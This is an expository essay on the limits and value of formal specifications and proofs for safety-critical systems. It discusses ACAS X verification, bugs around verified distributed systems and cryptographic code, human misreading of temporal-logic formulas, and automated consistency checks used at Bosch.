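A rule of the form "alarm → response" leaves out most of what went wrong in these accidents. It also has to state when the response is safe to begin. For Cruise's car, one possible rule (a reconstruction, not Cruise's wording) is

□( halt → ( ¬drive U cleared ) )

Here "halt" means the car has just come to rest after a collision, "drive" means it moves under its own power, and "cleared" means a person or a sensor has confirmed that nobody is under the car or touching it. A separate rule would have to make the car stop. The formula doesn't mention whether the impact was at the front or the side, so a mistake about its location no longer matters.

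The rule now depends on how "cleared" is determined, and a car that cannot detect what is underneath it has to ask someone. The "until" is also a problem because it requires clearance to come eventually. If the connection to the operators fails permanently, a car that correctly stays where it is violates the rule. A weaker form of "until" allows the car to wait forever, but then it can block the exit of a fire station indefinitely and still comply. A time limit would prevent that but bring back the risk of driving off with someone underneath. Engineers have to choose between these risks, probably differently for a motorway and a side street. Uber's one-second delay before braking shows that a rule for waiting can also do harm.

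If a response can repeat, the specification should limit its total effect as well as the effect of each activation. For MCAS, the total nose-down trim should never exceed what the pilots can counter with the control column alone. If the limit depends on people reacting, the specification should include their reaction time as an environment assumption and state the conditions, for example "within three seconds, with the stick shaker active and the speed readings in conflict." Engineers then know what to simulate. The NTSB similarly recommended that Boeing's safety assessments consider every alert that could accompany a failure.

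The specification should also describe the state the response leaves things in. Cruise's car came to its final stop with a tyre on the woman's leg, and emergency crews asked the operators to keep it still while they freed her. A bystander had called for help, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had. After an injury, a driverless car's response should include calling the emergency services.

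Verified controllers partly address this problem, because to prove a backup controller safe, engineers have to specify the states from which it may start. But if their model has no state with a person under the car, they can correctly prove that pulling over is safe in the model, even though it could injure someone in that position.

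## Does a mathematical proof prevent these failures?

Like a specification, a proof gives guarantees that depend on assumptions. It rules out only the failures it covers, and only if its assumptions hold.

Proofs have still been useful in practice, even though specifications can be wrong. Researchers wrote a formal safety rule for an aircraft collision avoidance system and used it to find dangerous advice while the system was still in development. Another team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three formally verified systems and found 16, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered.

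### When is it safe to tell a pilot to climb?

The collision avoidance system is ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry today. ACAS X is a runtime monitor that relies on the pilot to carry out its fallback response. It tracks nearby aircraft, and if one (the "intruder") becomes a threat, it issues an *advisory* to the pilot, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb." The advisory is meant to keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

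ACAS X chooses its advisories using a table of scores. An optimiser computed the scores, using a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, because unnecessary advisories disturb pilots. Nobody wrote a rule for when to advise a climb, and the table is too big for anyone to read.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers to check it (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They built their own model of two aircraft, derived from it the situations in which each advisory is safe, and compared those situations with the table rather than trying to prove the table safe.

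Take an advisory to climb at speed u, for an aircraft whose current vertical speed v is lower. The weakest response that still counts as obeying is to accelerate upwards at a, a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches u, and then hold that speed. After t seconds the aircraft has gained a height y(t) of

- ½at² + vt while it is still accelerating
- ut − (u − v)²/2a after that

The pilot may climb faster than this but not more slowly, so the aircraft is never below this path. Suppose the intruder flies level towards it, starting at distance r and relative height h, and the gap closes at speed c. The advisory is safe if, at every time t from now on,

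|r − ct| > 500 or h < y(t) − 100

That is, the intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path. The situations that meet this condition form the advisory's *safe region*. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program for proofs about systems that mix continuous motion with separate decisions, to prove that no near collision can happen if ACAS X issues each advisory only in its safe region and the pilot obeys. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the geometric part, estimates that a proof like theirs takes hundreds of hours of human work.

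The proof depends on these assumptions:

- ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and does not react.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn.
- The pilot starts to obey within a set delay, for which the design allows up to five seconds, and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. An advisory that strengthens an earlier one allows three seconds and requires a third of gravity.

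Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. The assumption about the pilot may be less likely to hold. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

### 648 billion situations

The table stores its scores at 648,591,384,375 grid points, each a combination of distances, speeds, angle and previous advisory. The safe regions were written as formulas, so checking a point took only arithmetic and the team could check nearly all of them. If the pilot responded after three seconds, the table's choice failed the safety condition at about 15.2 billion points (2.3 per cent) where a different advisory would have passed. The other 97.7 per cent includes points where no advisory would have passed, so it is not the share of points where the table was safe.

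A second comparison, in which the pilot responds immediately, gave a similar share of counterexamples. In one of them, two aircraft fly straight at each other, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass each other in about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. When they pass, the pilot's aircraft is about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

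But the table's advisory was "do not climb." If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending and passes only 67 feet below it, a near collision in an encounter that would have been safe without the advisory.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this mostly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it. A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports that the developers' simulations had independently found a very similar case.

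The comparison also showed that the researchers' rule was too strict. It required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and often strengthens a mild one later. Many of the billions of counterexamples were therefore false alarms. In the follow-up, the team proved a second condition, which accepts an advisory as long as a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot was supposed to react. The team turned these into test encounters for the developers.

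None of this proves that ACAS X is safe. The system blends the scores of neighbouring grid points when a situation falls between them, and it can produce an advisory that is not recommended at any of those points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

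Still, this work found bad advice in a development version, before any passenger depended on it, while investigators found the errors in MCAS and the A330's screening rules only after people had been hurt. More aircraft may soon carry ACAS X, because the NTSB wants it to replace TCAS wherever TCAS is mandatory, according to AIN (2026), and a bill summarised by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would require the upgrade.

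### An intruder that manoeuvres

Later work has relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. It proves that, after a safe advisory, the first pilot can always avoid a near collision, whatever the second does within stated limits. In some of its models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in another it can change direction.

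Letting the intruder manoeuvre added little to the simplest proof, which grew from 163 steps to 196 for changes of vertical speed and 242 for changes of direction. The proofs about correctable advisories are far longer, at 3,402 steps with a straight-flying intruder and 2,782 with one that climbs and descends. They do not yet allow the intruder to turn. The intruder must also be less manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile one. *Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, 2022) contains machine-checked results on when two turning paths can cross if the details of the turns are uncertain.

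Other researchers reused the safe regions in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), applying them to neural networks meant to replace the table. In some level-flight cases, the networks proved safe. In another case, a network advised a climb and then an unsafe descent.

All this was possible because the model included an explicit assumption about the intruder, which anyone could see and weaken. The A330's designers apparently never wrote down their assumption about faulty sensor units.

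### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

In fully verified software, the proof is about the program itself, whereas in ACAS X it was about a rule and the product was a table. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes of fully verified software, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or, in some designs, when a server crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program correctly.

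The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the systems with faulty networks and disks. They found bugs in these places:

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proved program and the network or disk | 11 | A server takes part of a message for the whole and crashes |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooks the message that the prover has crashed, and passes any program |
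| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Many of the interface bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. The proof of Chapar's algorithms was correct but assumed a reliable network, while Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When the network duplicated an old update, a server could apply it a second time and overwrite newer data.

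IronFleet's code checked for repeated requests, but its specification did not require this check. Suppose a client sends a request to add one to a counter, and the reply gets lost. The client cannot tell whether its request arrived, so it sends it again, and the servers should not add one a second time. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that the counter could reach any value after a single request.

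IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the gap. As they understood it, the standard of correctness they had proved did not include handling repeats, which the program running on top could filter out. They added a comment to the code explaining this. Their position is consistent, and the servers worked correctly all along. But a programmer who later broke the check by accident would have got no warning from the proof. According to MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a database built on such a specification would have been difficult to verify, so trying to verify one might have revealed the gap.

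The other specification bug was a check that could not fail. A test program for Chapar was supposed to confirm that if a post announcing a photo had arrived, the photo had too. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, after it had already established that the post read "Uploaded."

The zero in the table excludes one crash, which Fonseca and colleagues count under interface code. A Verdi server crashed when a copy that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function that failed came from proved code, but it ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover.

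Even so, the absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because the researchers searched specifically for them. They counted 12 in one year of bug reports for four similar systems without proofs, but they warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much more complex and have far more users.

A proof of the design alone gives weaker protection. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a machine-checked proof, but most Raft programs are ordinary code that people wrote from the published description. Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. One implementation, HashiCorp Raft, handled certain messages in parallel with its main work to save time, although the protocol assumes that a server does one thing at a time. As a result, two servers could permanently record different data in the same place.

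### A wrong number in a specification

A case reported in 2026 shows that a specification can be wrong while the code is right. ML-KEM is a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and it is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The company Cryspen publishes a partly verified implementation in its library libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes an error that had been in the library's formal specification since its first version in August 2024.

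The error was in a step called decompression, which takes a number x of d bits and calculates 3329x/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then drop the remainder. Here half the divisor is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 and belongs in the opposite step, compression. With d = 1, the results were:

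| x | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |

The program itself used the correct number, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But the build settings made the prover accept that part without checking it. The project's documentation listed the part as verified.

In the case Symbolic Software discusses, attempting a proof would have exposed the wrong number. The code and the specification gave different results, so nobody could have completed the proof. Symbolic Software's argument that even completed proofs would only have shown the code to be correct by the wrong definition therefore doesn't apply here. A proof compares two descriptions, and it can reveal an error in one unless the other contains the same error. On Mars Polar Lander, the programmers worked from requirements that lacked the crucial clause,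 so the code had the same gap. The ACAS X comparison was productive partly because the researchers had built their model independently of the one behind the table.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, had written on Cryspen's behalf that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's post criticizing the library was a reply. The wrong number refutes Bhargavan's claim only if a specification counts as "verified code" even when the proof that uses it never ran. In a longer paper, *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs.

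### Do proofs only move the errors?

These cases could be read as showing that proofs only move errors from the code into the specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument about security. If designers trust a part of the system that an attacker can control, and write that mistake into the specification, the proof will still succeed. When a proof fails shortly before a release, the team may also weaken the specification until the proof passes, which can look like ordinary engineering judgement.

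Proofs also create new places for errors. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows how a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, made a false proof of the theorem appear correct. Five of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications and verification tools, so they could not have existed if no one had tried to verify the systems.

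But none of those five made a server crash or return a wrong result. The other 11 were ordinary bugs in unverified code that the proofs did not cause. Systems without proofs probably have similar bugs in their interface code, as well as the protocol bugs that were absent here. The proofs therefore seem to have removed one kind of error rather than moved it elsewhere.

The second reading is that proofs confine errors to a smaller part of the system, where people can look for them. Fonseca and colleagues write that the interface components, including the specification, typically came to a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Bhargavan reports a similar pattern for HACL*, an older cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting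 code. The compiler's part of that code was only 1,800 lines.

A test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct, supports the same conclusion. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes 105 million runs on deliberately malformed or unusual files. The runs revealed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did reveal one in the software that runs Lean programs and a crash in a file reader that nobody had verified.

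For software like this, the evidence favours the second reading, though it comes from a handful of projects. That evidence is less reassuring for a car or an aircraft. Cryptographers can compare a specification with a published standard, which is how the wrong number in libcrux came to light. No such standard lists everything that can happen on a road, so a reader can check all of the few hundred lines and still miss a hazard that the specification leaves out.

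Gaps are hard to see even in a short specification. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it, because the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller. Fonseca and colleagues admit that IronFleet's missing requirement was not obvious to them at first, even though they were looking for errors.

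## Can people see that a formal specification is wrong?

People who review a formal specification often fail to notice that it allows the outcome they want to prevent. This happens even when the specification is only a few lines long and they know exactly which outcomes are bad. In the experiment that most resembles a safety review, the average participant scored lower than they would have by approving every specification without reading it.

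### Checking rules for a grid game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, recruited 62 adults, mostly from the general public but with some formal methods researchers, to check rules for a game of capture the flag. On a grid, the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each rule was a specification in signal temporal logic that limited the plans blue could make. Participants saw the starting positions and the rule, and chose one of three answers:

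- valid, because every plan that satisfies the rule wins
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses

The rule appeared as the raw formula, an indented English version, or a decision tree. After a tutorial and some practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

A made-up rule in the same style shows why this is hard:

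□[0,30] ¬caught ∧ ◇[0,20] flag ∧ ◇[0,30] home

In English, blue avoids capture for 30 steps, reaches the flag within 20 and is home within 30. A reader who looks for a winning plan finds one immediately, which is to fetch the flag and walk back. But if blue starts at home, the last part is already true at step 0. A blue player who walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the rule without winning. To exclude that plan, the rule has to require the return *after* the flag:

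□[0,30] ¬caught ∧ ◇[0,20]( flag ∧ ◇[0,10] home )

On average, participants chose the right answer 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but because half of the specifications were valid, always answering "valid" would have given about 50 per cent.

People gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but more wrong answers than right ones on invalid specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people stop looking once they find one winning plan. Finding one doesn't show that the specification is valid, because a single losing plan is enough to make it invalid.

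In a safety review, approving a rule that permits harm is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, because the engineer may put the harmful rule into service, whereas rejecting a good rule wastes some time.

### How strong is the bias?

The scoring may have exaggerated this bias. Participants who noticed that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason apparently got no credit, a penalty that could apply only to invalid specifications. In *STL* (2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues gave 55 people a simpler game and only two answers, valid or invalid. They were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. However, each person judged only ten specifications instead of 30, so a moderate bias would have been harder to detect.

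There is other evidence of this bias. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people judged whether a trace satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, and found signs that people had more trouble when the trace did not satisfy the formula. They also cite 1990s experiments by Vinter and colleagues that found a similar bias among trained computer scientists using Z, a specification language based on set theory. The bias has appeared in three notations, so it is probably real, even if the capture-the-flag figures overstate it.

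Vinter's participants also tended to fall back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. This supports Ladkin's practice of naming a variable "sensed touchdown" rather than "touchdown."

In a later study of Z by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent, according to Siu and colleagues. The two lower scores matter more here, because judging whether a rule is safe takes more than recognising its symbols.

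### Expertise and confidence

In the capture-the-flag experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied considerably even among the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field. These 13 were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A project manager therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals to recheck.

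The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Complexity had no significant effect either, though errors tended to increase slightly with it. The complexity result is less informative because the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

These results contradict researchers' frequent claim that humans can interpret the temporal-logic rules their software learns from data. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

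### An "always" that isn't there

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread formulas. They began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning that introduced linear temporal logic with a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

Most of their questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. One asked people to put this formula into English:

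red → ○○○red

The formula has no □, so it applies only to the first step: if the red light is on then, it must be on again three steps later. A natural misreading is that this must hold whenever the light is on. A trace where the light is off at the first step, on at the second and off from then on satisfies the formula, because the light is off at the only step where the condition applies. Four researchers with experience of the logic misread the formula this way, even though each saw only a random selection of the questions.

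In a monitor, leaving out "always" (□) could disable a safety rule without anyone noticing. If an engineer writes "close → ○brake" instead of "□(close → ○brake)", the monitor checks the condition only at the first tick. If the car is still parked then, with nothing near it, the verdict is "true" immediately and stays "true" for the rest of the drive. A missing "always" was also the most common error when people wrote formulas themselves.

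A second study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included people who attended a specialist symposium on temporal logic. The questions differed between the studies, so only the broad pattern is comparable:

| Group | Wrong answers when describing a formula | Wrong answers when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
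| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Symposium attendees, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Every group made more errors in writing formulas than in reading them. Reviewers may still miss an author's mistakes, because deciding whether every trace a formula allows is safe is harder than describing a short formula. A reviewer who shares the author's misconception will accept the same wrong formula.

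### From a game to a safety review

Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures to people checking real robots, and the figures may not hold there. Their participants learned the task in a single session, while a professional may have years of practice, a test bench and several weeks to do the check. Few participants were experts, and even formal methods experts rarely check specifications by hand. A wrong approval cost a participant 67 cents, and people might be more careful if a mistake could lead to an accident.

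But the game was also much easier than a real review. Only the blue team moved, and everyone knew what counted as losing. To find the flaw that affected Qantas flight 72, a reviewer of the screening rules would first have had to imagine a sensor unit that sent spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The experiments measure only whether people notice that a rule permits a harm someone has already described to them.

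If three reviewers each judged correctly 65 per cent of the time, as in the follow-up, and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 72 per cent of the time. If one objection were enough to send a rule back, the three would stop 96 per cent of the bad rules, but also 73 per cent of the good ones. Both schemes would stop fewer bad rules if the reviewers shared misconceptions.

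### Drawing examples

Hurley and colleagues ran their follow-up mainly to test whether people judge specifications better when they have to produce examples. Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the grid that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid." For one of these groups, a runtime monitor checked each path and rejected it if it violated the specification.

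| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, but the groups were small, with about 15 people or fewer in each after the researchers excluded those who had given up. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that drawing with a monitor could have raised accuracy by as much as 16 points or lowered it by as much as 6. The method may therefore have a benefit that was too small or too variable for a study of this size to detect.

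The exercise may also have encouraged people to look for winning paths when they needed to look for losing ones. On invalid specifications, people who drew without a monitor were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the rule when their answer was wrong than when it was right. They could draw three correct winning paths and wrongly conclude that the rule was valid. One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

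Hurley and colleagues propose building on this idea by training reviewers to look for losing cases, or by recruiting people who already do similar work, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. They also suggest that software could generate traces that only just satisfy a rule. Signal temporal logic makes this possible because it can measure how narrowly a trace passes. They did not test these proposals.

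### Training and example traces

The LTL Tutor, a free website, trains people on the known misconceptions. It generates wrong answers that each match a particular misconception, then gives learners more questions on the misconceptions they seem to have. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) report in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* that about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23 per cent of them wrongly. The researchers did not compare these users with people who learned in another way, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the tutor works.

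An explanation in ordinary language might also help. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret formulas with and without descriptions from a language model, then used the findings to improve the model's instructions. A plain translation may not help much, though, since the English format did not significantly improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag results.

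The most promising results come from PICK, a tool that has people judge traces instead of formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe it in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK starts with several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model. It finds traces on which the candidates disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each trace. A candidate is dropped after two judgements against it, so a single mistake by the user does not eliminate it.

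Take the requirement "red is on exactly once," which Greenman and colleagues used in their second study. Fourteen people wrote the first of these formulas, or an equivalent, when they needed something like the second:

◇( red ∧ ○□¬red )

¬red U ( red ∧ ○□¬red )

The first formula requires red to come on and then stay off, but it doesn't prevent red from having been on earlier. It therefore accepts a trace in which red is on, off, on again and then off forever, while the second formula rejects it. A user who wants red on exactly once can reject this trace without knowing any logic, and that counts against the first formula.

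In the user studies, PICK significantly improved accuracy for two other kinds of formal rule, text-matching patterns and access-control policies. For linear temporal logic, novices who used it did as well as people with training. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about this work, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report that users had to judge a median of between 8 and 13 traces for sets of three to nine candidates, which is manageable, at least for small formulas.

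PICK also addresses the affirmation bias fairly directly. The software presents a bad trace that the rule allows, so the user only has to recognise it as bad rather than think of one. If the user's judgements eliminate every candidate, the software reports that none fits, which is safer than returning the least bad one.

However, if all the candidates contain the same error, the method gives the software no basis for choosing a trace that exposes it. A trace also contains only the signals someone chose to include. A reviewer could therefore judge every trace correctly and still approve a braking rule that ignores oncoming vehicles.

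## What errors can software find in a specification?

Software can also check a specification without anyone judging traces, by looking for faults that would be wrong in any specification, such as a rule that nothing can break or two rules that nothing can obey together. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of such checks at the German car supplier Bosch, where they found 100 major problems in requirements that engineers had already reviewed several times. But most of these checks use only the formulas, so they can't show that a number in a rule is too small for a real road.

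### Rules that nothing can break

A rule is *satisfiable* if at least one trace satisfies it. Rozier recommends testing each rule, its negation, and all the rules for a system together. If no trace satisfies the rule, every system violates it. If no trace satisfies the negation, the rule is a *tautology*. No system can violate it, so a monitor built from it never raises an alarm. If no trace satisfies the whole set, the rules contradict each other. To run each test, engineers can give a model checker a model that produces every possible trace and have it search for a satisfying one.

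Tautologies can look reasonable. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate a requirement about a car's speed, v. At some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed should go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. Someone with a background in formal logic wrote

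◇[0,30]( v > 100 → □[0,20] ( v > 100 ) )

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which satisfies the formula. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the formula is true from the start. A parked car therefore passes, because the formula has an arrow where it should have an "and".

A satisfiability check is easy to pass, because only one trace has to satisfy the specification. The braking rule with no deadline passes because some traces satisfy it, though others violate it. The check doesn't show that a car braking after the crash also satisfies the rule.

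The checking software can be wrong too. In experiments that Rozier describes, model checkers that handle large sets of states at once always gave the right answer, but none of those that examine states one by one was always right.

### Rules whose trigger never comes

The rule "whenever p, eventually q", or □(p → ◇q), and its negation are both satisfiable, but the rule is vacuous if p never occurs. A vacuity check looks for such cases by replacing part of the formula, for example with "false", and testing whether the result changes. If it doesn't, that part has no effect.

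Software can sometimes find an error just by comparing the requirements in a specification with each other. In an example from Langenfeld and colleagues, one requirement is that signal A is never on, and another is that whenever A is on, signal C must stay off for at least two time units. The second requirement can never apply, so either it is superfluous or the first is a mistake.

In other cases the problem shows up only in a system's traces. Dokhanchi and colleagues tested a simulated automatic gearbox against the rule that it must not shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 simulated drives the gearbox never shifted from second to first, so only 11 drives tested the rule.

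Another of their requirements says that the car exceeds a speed of 80 within ten seconds and that, from then on, the engine stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute. Its formula again has an arrow where the English has "and":

◇[0,10]( v ≥ 80 → □[0,30] ( engine speed ≤ 4500 ) )

A car that stays above 80 with its engine racing violates this formula, so it is not a tautology. But any drive that starts below 80 satisfies it. In 1,996 of 2,000 simulated drives, the car did not reach 80 in the first ten seconds, so all 1,996 should have failed under the English requirement. Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest using such results to choose better test cases, but here a better formula would help more.

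Someone has to interpret a vacuity warning, because a rule for an emergency should not be triggered on most drives, and a warning about it may be harmless. A rule can also be wrong without causing a warning. If a braking rule covers only stationary obstacles, the first parked car triggers it, so the vacuity check doesn't reveal that oncoming vehicles are missing.

Dokhanchi and colleagues also ran their software on 87 formulas from an earlier user study. In that study, twenty people from Arizona State University, with little or no experience of requirements, and ten from industry used a graphical tool to formalise ten requirements for a car.

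| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Impossible to satisfy, or a tautology | 5 |
| Redundant part | 9 |
| Vacuous part | 5 |
| Passed all three checks | 68 |

Part of a rule is redundant if the rest of the rule already implies it. For the requirement that the speed stay above 100 for 20 seconds, one person wrote that the speed exceeds 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and at some time in the first 20. The 20-second part implies the 30-second part, and neither requires the speed to stay high. Redundancy is a weaker warning than vacuity, though. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, note that it doesn't in itself indicate a defect and is sometimes inevitable.

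The software flagged 22 per cent of the formulas, mostly the work of beginners. The other 78 per cent could still be wrong. For example, one task was to keep the speed below 160, and the software would not have flagged a formula with 60 typed by mistake.

### Deadlines that collide

Two requirements can be compatible on most traces and still collide on a few. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, give an example about a car's infrared lamps. In slightly simplified form, it has these rules:

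- If a test request arrives while the lamps are off, they must come on within 10 seconds.
- During a test request, and for 6 seconds after it ends, the lamps must be off.

Suppose a request arrives at second 4 and lasts until second 10. One rule then requires the lamps to come on by second 14, and another requires them to stay off until second 16. At second 14 the system has broken neither rule, but whatever it does next will break one. A set of timed requirements is *rt-inconsistent* ("rt" for "real-time") if it allows a dead end like this. A satisfiability check misses the problem because a request that lasts only one second causes no conflict.

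Engineers can repair the set by weakening a rule, or by adding rules that a request lasts at most 3 seconds and that the next one comes at least 10 seconds later. If the requests come from outside the device, for instance from a garage's test equipment, these added rules are environment assumptions. The set then passes the check even if the equipment violates them.

Post, who worked at Bosch, and two university researchers tried the check on six sets of requirements from the company's car projects. Each set had only 9 to 17 requirements, and engineers had reviewed all of them thoroughly. None of the sets was contradictory in the ordinary sense. The software ran out of memory on the largest set, but it found timing conflicts in three of the other five. Repairing one set of ten requirements meant adding seven, deleting two and changing five.

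Langenfeld, Post and colleagues later built a faster tool and applied it to the specifications of ten Bosch devices, which had 26 to 701 requirements each. It found 300 timing conflicts and nine vacuous requirements. These included the 100 major problems, and newer requirements had already replaced many of the others. One bad requirement can conflict with several others, so there were probably fewer than 300 separate mistakes. One specification with 100 requirements had 109 conflicts. Nearly 70 per cent of everything the project found, including typos and open questions, led Bosch to correct a requirement, and the rest led to corrections in the formal version.

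The tool's developers ran this study themselves, without a comparison group. But engineers had already reviewed these requirements by hand, so the conflicts are good evidence that the check finds errors people miss.

To handle large specifications, the tool compared timed requirements only in pairs, so it could miss a conflict that appears only when three are combined. It also ran out of time on 19 comparisons. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) studies other partial checks but leaves open which best balances thoroughness and speed.

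### What no controller can guarantee

The timing check is satisfied if every situation has some way out, even one that depends on luck. A car with the following rules shows why this may not be enough:

- On a clear road, drive at 20 metres per second.
- Always stop before an obstacle.
- Never brake harder than 8 metres per second squared.

The rules are satisfiable, because the road may stay clear forever. Suppose a child runs into the road 10 metres ahead. To stop in time, the car would have to brake at 20 metres per second squared, which the rules forbid. The rules can still pass the timing check, because the child might leave the road before the car arrives.

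A set of rules is *realizable* if some system can meet all of them whatever the environment does within the assumptions. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) calls checking this essential for requirements. The check works like a game in which the environment controls when and where obstacles appear and the controller sets the braking. The rules are realizable if the controller has a strategy that always wins. These rules are unrealizable because no strategy can meet them all if a child appears 10 metres ahead and stays there.

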